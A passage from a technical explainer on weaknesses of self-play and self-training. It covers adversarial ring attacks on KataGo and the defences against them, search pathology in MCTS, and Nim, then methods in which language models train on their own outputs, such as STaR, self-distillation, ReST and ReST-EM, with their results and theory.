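The experiments establish only part of this account. They show that the network misjudges rings, that its predictions are much worse in games the attacker wins than in self-play, and that long searches often fail to correct it. They don't show how many rings an opponent could have captured in KataGo's self-play games, or how training preserved the error. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the attacker's games look unlike KataGo's training games, but they say this about the passing trick.

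However, the account predicts that if the only problem is that rings are rare, training on more of them should remove it.

### Defences and the attacks that followed

From December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08 per cent of its self-play games to start from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the new versions of KataGo, the attacker won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

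Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. In the first, KataGo and an attacker trained in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the current attacker, playing 18 per cent of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.

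The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 simulations per move and won two of three games against professionals.

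New attacks defeated all of these programs, though not always at long searches:

| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
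| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is a new kind of attack. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The gift attack was less effective than the ring attacks against longer searches.

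Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because rings were common in the arms race training. With a little search, the final program nearly always beat the attackers it had already faced, but it still lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. To a human, these variations are subtle and about equally easy to defend against. The network seems to have learned the particular shapes in its training data but not the general rule that covers them.

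The vision transformer's losses show that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, although a much deeper transformer or another design might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues consider two main remaining explanations, AlphaZero-style training and deep learning in general. They lean towards self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may explore too little and develop habits that its opponent never exploits. But the transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A better test would train a similar network against a varied population of opponents, or with one of the methods that approximate unexploitable play in poker and Stratego. Tseng and colleagues recommend such methods but didn't test them.

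The defences did make attacks harder. In the table, the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when the defender's search grew from 512 to 4,096 simulations. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so a faster way of finding attacks would let the defender train against many more of them. No one yet knows whether any feasible number would be enough.

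### What more search repairs

Wang and colleagues tested larger searches on ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake after 1,600 simulations. KataGo ranked a correct move first in two of them with 5,000 simulations, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000, and eight with 500,000. More search therefore corrects many of these errors, as the falling win rates in the first table also suggest.

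But these positions came from an attacker that had trained against searches of at most 256 simulations. The attacker that trained against longer searches learned attacks that KataGo had to look further ahead to detect. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million simulations, it captured the ring on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves for the earlier attacker. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

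Search has much less chance of correcting the network during training. KataGo's training searches used at most 1,500 simulations, slightly fewer than the searches that failed in all ten test positions. Even when a ring in danger came up in self-play, the policy target could easily have contained the same mistake.

### When a longer search chooses worse moves

More search helped KataGo, but too slowly. In some games, more search can make decisions worse even if every evaluation is correct. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied this effect in artificial two-player games (*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, 2022). It occurs because MCTS averages the results of all the lines it tries, including those that contain mistakes.

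Consider a game in which each player always has two moves, and a player in a winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win. Suppose the first player is winning. The share of positions that are won for the first player is 1 after the right move and 0 after the wrong one. One move later, the share below the right move is still 1, because the opponent has no good reply. The share below the wrong move is 0.5, because one of the opponent's two replies is a mistake. The gap between the shares has fallen from 1 to 0.5. It halves again with each further move, and after ten moves it is about 0.001.

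If the search spreads its simulations evenly, most of the positions it examines lie near the bottom of its tree. As the tree grows, the right and wrong moves therefore end up with almost equal averages, and small irregularities in the tree can determine which looks better. A search that soon concentrates on each side's best replies avoids this problem, because mistaken moves contribute little to its averages.

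Nguyen and Ramanujan varied the "critical rate" of their games. In a winning position at least one move keeps the win, and the critical rate is the probability that any other move loses it. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran UCT, the search formula from plain MCTS, with 10 to 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse decisions in every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

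They also prove that the effect can occur with perfect evaluations when the critical rate is 1. Their proof makes the search spread evenly by setting the exploration constant c to at least √(N³/(2 log N)), where N is the number of simulations. For N = 100 this is about 330, far from normal practice; the plain search in the Hex experiments used 0.25. However, they also found the effect in experiments with much smaller values of c than the theorem requires.

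Unforgiving positions are common in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated a critical rate above 0.9 for 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled. But the rate varies between chess positions, while their artificial games hold it constant. They also found few signs of the effect in P-games, an older family of artificial games, and didn't test whether it occurs in real games. AlphaZero's search also differs from the search they studied, because its policy network steers simulations towards a few moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the search budget before assuming that a longer search will help.

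### Nim, where the correct move is known

Nobody knows the correct move in most Go positions, so an attack reveals a program's error only after someone has found a way to exploit it. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, where a short calculation gives every winning move. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

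To find the winning moves, write the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, a winning move makes every column even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9:

| Heap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0001 | 0001 |
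| Second | 0011 | 0011 |
| Third | 0101 | 0101 |
| Fourth | 0101 | 0101 |
| Fifth | 1001 | 0010 |

Parity, whether a count is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. Part of a Go or chess board usually gives some indication of who is winning, but in Nim a single unseen heap can change who is winning.

Zhou and Riis started with a board of five heaps, containing 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then added a heap of 11 for the second board and a heap of 13 for the third. The program used 50 simulations per move with five heaps, 60 with six and 100 with seven.

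| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network in telling wins from losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

The policy network's move choices declined in a similar way, and on seven heaps they were hardly better than random. Yet the training losses fell on all three boards, and the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions generally rose, although on seven heaps it levelled off after about 420 rounds. The network was learning to match its training targets and beat its earlier versions, but its knowledge of the game remained poor.

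In the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the policy network gave 97.4 per cent of its probability to taking eight counters from the last heap, which loses. The value network correctly rated the resulting position as bad, but the search still didn't find the winning move. That move's share of the visits works out to about one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in more than 4 million. The value network presumably misjudged the position after the winning move too, since a good evaluation would have led the search to visit that move more often. Because the visit shares are the policy target, training on the longer search would give the winning move even less probability than training on a short one.

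More search did help in a position with six heaps. The only winning move had three visits after 1,024 simulations, 54 per cent of visits after 65,536, and 99 per cent after about 4 million. The policy network had assigned a probability of only 47 per cent to the wrong move it rated highest, so the search could explore other moves more.

Zhou and Riis found a comparable failure in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Even after examining more than a million positions, it missed a forced checkmate in five moves that a traditional chess program would find almost at once. The policy network had given the first move a fairly high probability, 16.5 per cent, so the problem was probably with the later moves.

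Two controlled experiments with five heaps suggest that parity causes most of the network's trouble with Nim. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that store a separate policy and value for each position. The tables were about 80 per cent accurate for both moves and values, which is roughly twice the network's accuracy for moves and close to its accuracy for values. In the other, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy under these rules is to take one counter at a time, which doesn't require parity, and the same kind of network learned it within ten rounds.

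These results support the explanation that some rules are hard for networks to learn, whichever positions they train on. They don't rule out that a lack of suitable positions also contributed. A table learns nothing about a position until a game reaches it, and the tables' accuracy rose with the number of positions visited. On seven heaps, where no table served as a control, short searches and too few games may be partly responsible for the poor results. The network was also a small recurrent one that reads the heaps in order, although their order doesn't matter in Nim. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that a more suitable design might do better.

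They use the word "champion" for a program that gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, and "expert" for one that finds the best move in every legal position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, after which every move removes one heap. A program that has memorised this opening move is a champion. An expert must also choose correctly when the larger heap is still there and any number of the others have gone, and the correct move depends on whether that number is odd or even.

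Zhou and Riis treat a program's rating against its earlier versions as a measure of champion-level play. KataGo's loss to the attacker from the ordinary starting position suggests that this measure overstates a program's strength. KataGo's earlier versions shared its habits and never steered the game towards a ring that they could capture. Training an attacker against a frozen copy is a more demanding test, because the attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on how often a hostile opponent can beat the program. But failing to find an attack is weak evidence of safety. Players and analysts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring before.

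## STaR and learning from reasoning that reached the right answer

KataGo's weakness probably lasted because its own network supplied most of the scores in its search. For many questions given to a language model, the scores can instead come from checking against a known answer. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), built a training loop on such answers. The model writes out its reasoning, called a rationale, before it answers, and then trains on the rationales that led to the right answer. Nothing checks the reasoning itself, so the model also trains on faulty rationales that happen to reach the right answer.

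### The algorithm

STaR needs a pretrained language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples that include rationales. Each round has five steps:

1. Show the model the worked examples and have it write a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the texts whose answer is right.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new rationale. Keep the text if it ends in that answer.
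4. Remove the hints, so that the model seems to have solved these questions unaided.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the texts kept in this round.

The newly trained model then writes the rationales for the next round. Training starts from the original model each time to avoid overfitting.

Zelikman and colleagues added the hints because, without them, the loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions. A question that the model always fails contributes nothing to training. *AdaSTaR* (2025) describes later versions that draw several samples per question and use no hints. Some also continue training the latest model instead of restarting from the original one.

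### Results in 2022

The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, so the comparisons between methods are now more informative than the scores. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
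| Training on the answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger than the one trained with STaR, reached 73.0 per cent on CommonsenseQA after training on the answers alone. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until its performance levelled off and reported the best result, which slightly overstates its performance.

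In a third task, the model added two numbers of up to five digits, writing out the sum column by column. After 16 rounds it got 89.5 per cent right, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on answers alone. Without hints, it made little progress on longer sums until it had mastered shorter ones. One round with hints raised its accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent.

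Hints made little difference on GSM8K, where they added usable rationales for only 0.5 per cent of the questions. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve through the loop even on arithmetic. Both results show that the loop can't learn from solutions the model never writes.

### The target is the policy conditioned on success

Let y be everything the model writes in response to a question x, rationale and answer together. Let R(y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's chance of success is then p = Σ π(y|x)R(y), summed over all possible texts. If the model samples from its policy and we discard the failures, the remaining texts follow the distribution

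π₊(y|x) = π(y|x) R(y) / p.

This target is the current policy conditioned on success. Wrong texts have zero probability, and every right text is 1/p times as likely as before. (STaR itself takes roughly the single most probable text for each question, so it sees only a small part of the target.)

The same rule applies to each token, the short piece of text that a language model produces at each step. The target multiplies a token's probability by the ratio of the chance of success after the token to the chance before it. If a token raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, the target makes that token 1.6 times as likely. Ghosh and colleagues studied this improvement step, which multiplies each action's probability by its action value.

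Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that conditioning a policy exactly on success never lowers its success rate, though it may barely raise it. In his example, a policy chooses evenly between two levers that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. Successful trials use the second lever 50.5 per cent of the time, so one round of conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1 per cent of the possible gain. The policy takes 230 rounds to reach a 99 per cent probability of choosing the better lever.

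Conditioning is much faster for a single question with a fixed answer. Every text is either right or wrong, so one exact round would raise the success rate from p to 1, provided p is above zero. Real training falls short because it uses few samples and one network must answer all the questions. The levers are a better comparison for new questions, because a way of reasoning that succeeds on one question may fail on the next.

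### Average p or average log p

With many questions, the rule for keeping samples affects what the loop maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analysed two common rules. Suppose that the model draws M samples per question. If every correct sample counts equally, a small training step raises, on average, the mean of p over the questions. The other rule gives the same total weight to every question with at least one correct sample, for example by keeping one of its correct samples at random. A small step then raises the mean of

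log p + H_M + Σ (1−p)^r / r, summed over all r greater than M,

where H_M doesn't depend on p. The sum shrinks as M grows, so with plentiful samples this rule comes close to raising the mean of log p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to log p, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds only 0.011. The second rule therefore puts much more weight on hard questions.

With 16 samples per question, an easy question with p = 0.9 yields 14.4 correct samples on average, and a hard one with p = 0.01 yields 0.16. The chance that the hard question yields any correct sample is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent.

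| Rule | Training examples from the easy question for each one from the hard question | Weight of a small rise in p on the hard question, relative to the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct sample | 90 | 1 |
| Keep one correct sample from 16 draws | 6.7 | 13 |
| Keep one correct sample from unlimited draws | 1 | 90 |

The second row describes an average over many rounds. The hard question is missing in 85 per cent of rounds, and it would take about 300 draws for it to appear in 95 per cent of them. With one draw per question, the two rules are identical, and both raise average p.

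GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to each question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In an idealised version that Davis and Recht analyse, the relative weight in the last column would be about 3.

Neither objective is obviously better. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary supervised learning maximises average log p when each question has one correct label. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer average log p to average p, because a policy that could answer every question correctly would maximise both. But a model that can't do so may have to trade accuracy on easy questions against accuracy on hard ones, and then the choice of objective matters.

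### How lucky reasoning survives the filter

Suppose that the model answers a question with sound reasoning and a correct answer 40 per cent of the time, with faulty reasoning and a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, and with a wrong answer otherwise. One exact round doubles the first two shares:

| | Sound and correct | Lucky and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 10% | 50% |
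| After one round | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| After any further round | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The success rate is now perfect, but lucky answers are twice as common as before. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives a formula that explains why further rounds don't help. When a single choice decides the result, its probability after k rounds is proportional to π₀(a)R(a)^k, where π₀ is the starting policy and R(a) is the choice's average reward. Sound and lucky texts both have a reward of 1, so their ratio stays at four to one. Brun and Sun also prove that, under mild conditions, repeated conditioning converges to the highest value reachable with actions the starting policy sometimes takes. The policy in the table has already reached that value, so it is a fixed point.

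Across many questions, the filter does make habits that often fail less common. Suppose the model reasons soundly half the time, succeeding in 90 per cent of those cases, and guesses among five options the other half, succeeding in 20 per cent. If each round uses new questions and the model can only learn how often to use each habit, the share of guesses falls from 50 per cent to 18, then 5, then 1. A flawed shortcut that works 80 per cent of the time disappears much more slowly, taking about six rounds to halve in frequency relative to sound reasoning.

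On CommonsenseQA, a model can easily reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, because random guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. When asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home, the model correctly chose "tree", but its reason was that squirrels are not small dogs. Zelikman and colleagues also found that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random, produced more right answers from wrong reasoning. Models trained on those samples were consistently worse than models trained without them, and in arithmetic their written working gradually became meaningless.

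*FAPO* (2025) reports flawed rationales in 20 to 40 per cent of the correct answers from various language models. Their share was highest early in reinforcement learning and then fell substantially, but never to zero. We would expect roughly this pattern if some flawed methods fail often and others nearly always give the right answer. *FAPO* also finds that flawed rationales help at first, because an imperfect method that reaches the answer gives the model something to learn from.

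Stronger models make these mistakes too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models on 32 mathematics questions. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and in 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates overstate how common such answers are, because the test used only questions on which a weaker model's correct answers had all come from faulty reasoning.

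### Checking steps and learning from failures

One remedy is to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a separate model scores each step, and the training procedure discards the correct answers with the lowest scores. Before filtering, Anthropic's model Claude judged the reasoning faulty in 26 per cent of correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Discarding the lower-scoring half removed 66 per cent of these flawed answers, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50 per cent. By these figures, about 18 per cent of the remaining answers are still flawed, and the filter also discards 44 per cent of the sound ones. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* proposes scoring the reasoning against a rubric. Both methods add a judgement that can be wrong, whereas comparing an answer with the known one is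 nearly free of error.

STaR also discards every failed attempt. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used the failures to train a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. In each of three rounds, the main model wrote 16 solutions per problem. The correct ones became its training data, and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions trained the verifier. In use, the main model writes many solutions and the verifier picks one.

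With models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, V-STaR beat both STaR-style training and a verifier trained on solutions from a fixed model, by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Part of its advantage over STaR-style training comes from extra computation at inference, because V-STaR chose from 64 solutions while the STaR-style model generated only one. The comparison with the other verifier is fairer because that verifier also chose from 64.

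The verifier learns from final answers, so solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning are labeled correct in its training data. It might still learn to give a faulty method low scores if that method fails on most other problems. Hosseini and colleagues had the verifier select up to 8 of the correct solutions among 64 samples to see whether this would improve the training data. They found no substantial gain, but they tried this only on programming problems. Faulty reasoning is less likely to go unnoticed there because the program is itself the answer and tests check what it does.

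### Hints as a second kind of improvement step

Filtering improves on the policy by drawing more samples, and a hint does so by giving the same model more information. By Bayes' rule, filtering samples from the policy's distribution of rationales given that the answer is right. Ideally, the model with the hint would sample from that distribution too. When p = 0.01, it could then write in one attempt the kind of rationale that filtering finds once in 100 attempts. It would also produce rationales that reach the right answer by luck in the same proportion as filtering does.

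Real models can reach a hinted answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. Asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, and given "train station" as the hint, the model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that the answer was the train station. Zelikman and colleagues call this short-cutting.

It appeared in experiments that left some hints in the training examples so that the model wouldn't lose the ability to use them. In versions that dropped the worked examples from the prompt after the first round, the model gradually got worse at reasoning from a hint. If the hint stops changing what the model writes, this step can't improve the model any further, even if the model still answers badly without the hint.

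### On-policy self-distillation

In 2026 several groups made extra information the basis of the whole improvement step. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student receives only the question. The teacher also receives an expert's response to that question, called a demonstration. Training repeats three steps:

1. The student writes a response.
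2. At each position in that response, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Here the student writes the training text, whereas in STaR the model with the hint writes it. Training therefore covers the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to, as in DAgger. In one comparison using the same teacher, training on the student's texts worked better than training on the teacher's.

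The method needs no checker or explicit reward, because the learner supplies both the candidates and their scores, and only the demonstration comes from outside. The implicit reward for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the reward is log 4, or 1.39. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the reward is −1.61.

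This works if the teacher is close to the best policy that stays near the current one. Formally, the teacher's probability for a response y should be proportional to π(y|x)e^(r(y)/β), where r is the true reward and β limits the change. For rewards of 0 and 1, this approaches STaR's success-conditioned target as β goes to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the assumption on a task in which a 7-billion-parameter model had to choose the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42 per cent of cases alone and 100 per cent with the demonstration. Because the demonstration contains a correct response to the same request, they also read 50 of the teacher's rationales and found all of them valid. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on the demonstrations.

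The student did better than models trained directly on demonstrations and lost less of its earlier ability. After learning about natural disasters that occurred in 2025, it answered 89 per cent of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80 per cent for direct training. On questions that used the same facts indirectly, it scored 98 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for direct training. Another experiment used medical answers without rationales to train a model that reasons at length. Direct training lowered the model's accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and shortened its responses, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7 per cent.

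The gains depend on how well the model can use a demonstration. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than direct training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but did better by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion. Self-distillation also took about four times as long to train. The student sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training removed most of this, but Shenfeld and colleagues call that a heuristic fix.

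### Results on unseen problems

These comparisons were with other ways of learning from demonstrations. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two related methods, SDPO and OPSD, with reinforcement learning, using models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In SDPO, the teacher receives a different attempt by the model that succeeded, along with any error messages, while in OPSD it receives a reference solution.

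SDPO's developers had reported better results than GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. They had trained on all the problems with half the tests hidden, then evaluated on the same problems with all the tests. Adhinarta and colleagues instead kept half the problems out of training. On those unseen problems, accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model | SDPO | GRPO |
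|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO gained 17 to 18 points on the problems used in training, even on hidden tests, so it had learned to solve those particular problems. It also produced fewer distinct solutions to them than GRPO. In science and tool use, SDPO and GRPO did about equally well in the subject they trained on. But in four of the five subjects, training with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the others by 7 to 17 points. GRPO never lowered that average by more than about 2 points.

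For OPSD, the reference solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities. Most of the reported gain came from running the teacher, but not the student, in a mode that encourages long reasoning. The student picked up some of that style.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tested the theory directly. If the teacher were the ideal policy, each update would point in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. On held-out problems, the updates from both methods followed this direction less closely than GRPO's did, and they often pointed away from it. This is evidence that the teacher isn't the ideal policy in these two methods. The experiments didn't cover Shenfeld and colleagues' method, which uses expert demonstrations.

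A likely cause is that some of the teacher's confidence comes from information the student will never have. If the prompt contains the answer 12, the teacher can write "12" before doing the calculation. The student can match this on a training question only by memorising the number, and it may learn to state a number too early on new questions. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes this as leakage of privileged information.

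The teacher's certainty can also change how the student reasons. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that training on correct reasoning can substantially reduce performance if the training suppresses expressions of uncertainty too strongly. A model that writes "wait" or "perhaps" often then checks its work. The teacher already has the solution and has less reason to express uncertainty, so a student that imitates it may stop checking.

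In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review this work in mathematics. They identify the main failure as a progressive narrowing of the reasoning paths the model can produce, and relate it to which tokens the teacher guides, what information the teacher sees, and how the guidance changes during training. Most of the fixes that *DemoPSD* lists restrict the guidance to certain prompts or to positions chosen based on the teacher's uncertainty. Another fix, RLSD, uses the teacher only to set the size of each update.

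## ReST, ReST-EM and the effect of repeated rounds

STaR samples roughly one solution per question in each round. ReST and ReST-EM, two later methods from Google DeepMind, sample many outputs per prompt and train only on the good ones. Exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, but in practice the gains shrank after the first round and sometimes reversed.

### ReST: one batch of samples, several rounds of training

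Sampling from a large model costs far more than reusing samples it has already produced. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, therefore get several training steps out of each batch. Their method alternates between two kinds of step:

1. **Grow.** The current policy writes many outputs for every prompt. A reward model scores these outputs and the human-written ones in the original data.
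2. **Improve.** The policy trains on everything that scores above a threshold. The threshold then rises, and the policy trains again on the smaller set that remains.

Each Improve step continues training the policy from the previous one at a lower learning rate, because language models quickly overfit small datasets. After the final Improve step, the policy generates the next batch.

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation. Their reward model, Metric X, scores a translation from 0 to 1 using the source sentence but no human reference translation. They raised the threshold for keeping a translation from 0.7 to as high as 0.99. Suppose a batch contains 100 translations of one sentence, with scores spread evenly over the scale. A threshold of 0.7 keeps 30 of them, with an average score of 0.85, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps ten, with an average of 0.95. A higher threshold gives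 a better target from the same samples, but finding translations better than the best sample takes another Grow step. Because the threshold is the same for every sentence, a sentence whose translations all score below it drops out of training.

These are the average rewards for translation from German to English, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on human translations | 70.9 |
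| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 71.6 |

Training on the model's own unfiltered output added only one point, so nearly all the gain came from selection. The second Grow step added 5.3 points here but only 0.8 when Gulcehre and colleagues translated web text from English to Chinese.

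Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They rated one Grow step best, although a second raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues think that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy produces text less like the reward model's training data, and that each Grow step increases the risk of overfitting to the reward model's mistakes.

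### ReST-EM: a checker, a cap and a fresh start

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, removed the learned scorer. Their version, ReST-EM, uses problems whose results a program can check. The program compares final answers with known ones for competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and runs tests for introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. Because rewards are only 0 or 1, every threshold between them selects the same samples, so one training step per batch is enough.

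In each round, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 APPS problems. Training uses at most ten correct solutions per problem. If the model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, 32 samples of each yield about 29 and three correct solutions. The cap reduces the ratio of easy to hard solutions in the training data from nine to one to about three to one.

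Training then restarts from the original pretrained model, as in STaR, so only the data carries over between rounds. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing from the latest model, as ReST does. Accuracy on APPS was similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems it hadn't trained on.

### Why an exact round can't lower the success rate

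The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Imagine that we observe only that the policy succeeded, and that the text it wrote is hidden. As before, the success rate on one question is p(π) = Σ π(y)R(y), where R(y) is 1 for a correct text and 0 for a wrong one. Let q be any distribution over correct texts. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

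log p(π) ≥ Σ q(y) log [π(y)R(y)/q(y)].

Call the right-hand side L(π, q). Each round raises it in two steps.

The expectation step holds the policy π fixed and chooses the q that maximizes L(π, q), which is q(y) = π(y)R(y)/p(π). This is the success-conditioned target that STaR approximates. With this q, the ratio inside the logarithm equals p(π) for every correct text, so L(π, q) equals log p(π).

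The maximisation step holds q fixed and looks for the policy π′ with the highest L(π′, q). Only the term Σ q(y) log π′(y) depends on the policy, and maximising it is ordinary supervised training on the correct texts. Since the old policy was one of the options,

log p(π′) ≥ L(π′, q) ≥ L(π, q) = log p(π).

The new policy therefore succeeds at least as often as the old one. This holds even if the fit is imperfect, as long as the new policy gives the correct texts an average log-probability at least as high as the old policy did. In the earlier example of situations A and B, fitting could make the policy worse because the target ignored how much each choice was worth, whereas here the reward determines how much weight each text gets.

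With many questions, the guarantee depends on which of the two rules that Davis and Recht analysed is used. Counting every correct sample equally protects the average success rate. Giving every question the same total weight protects only the average of log p, so accuracy can drop. For example, if one question's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while another's rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the average of log p increases, but average accuracy falls from 45.5 to 31 per cent. ReST-EM's cap of ten solutions puts it between the two rules, so neither guarantee strictly applies.

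The larger problem is the expectation step, which approximates the whole target distribution with a few samples. If the model solves a question 2 per cent of the time, 32 samples will include no correct solution about half the time. Singh and colleagues had correct model-written solutions for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems, so about a third of the problems contributed nothing to training. On the rest, the model can become more likely to reproduce the sampled solutions without getting better at writing different ones. The guarantee also covers only the questions used in training.

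### When repeated rounds reach the best policy

A success rate that never falls may still stop rising too early. In general, expectation-maximisation may settle at a local optimum, or at a saddle point, where small changes bring no immediate gain. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that this can't happen under certain conditions. Reward-weighted regression is the same procedure with graded rewards and decisions that may take many steps. If its calculations are exact, each round is the improvement step that Ghosh and colleagues studied:

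new π(a|s) = π(a|s) Q(s, a)/V(s).

The value of a state rises whenever the actions that the policy takes there differ in value. Each round multiplies the ratio between two actions' probabilities by the ratio of their values. Once the values have nearly settled, each round therefore reduces a worse action's probability, relative to the best action's, by at least a fixed fraction. The distance from the optimal value shrinks at least geometrically when there are finitely many states and actions, but may shrink more slowly when actions are continuous.

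The proof by Štrupl and colleagues has four main conditions. Every reward must be positive, the starting policy must give every action some probability, the values must be exact, and the policy must be free to choose a separate distribution in every state. Estimated values violate the third condition, and a neural network policy violates the fourth.

Adding a constant to all rewards can make them positive without changing which policy is best, but it slows learning. If two actions are worth 1 and 2, the better action's probability relative to the other doubles every round. With 100 added to both values, the same doubling takes about 70 rounds.

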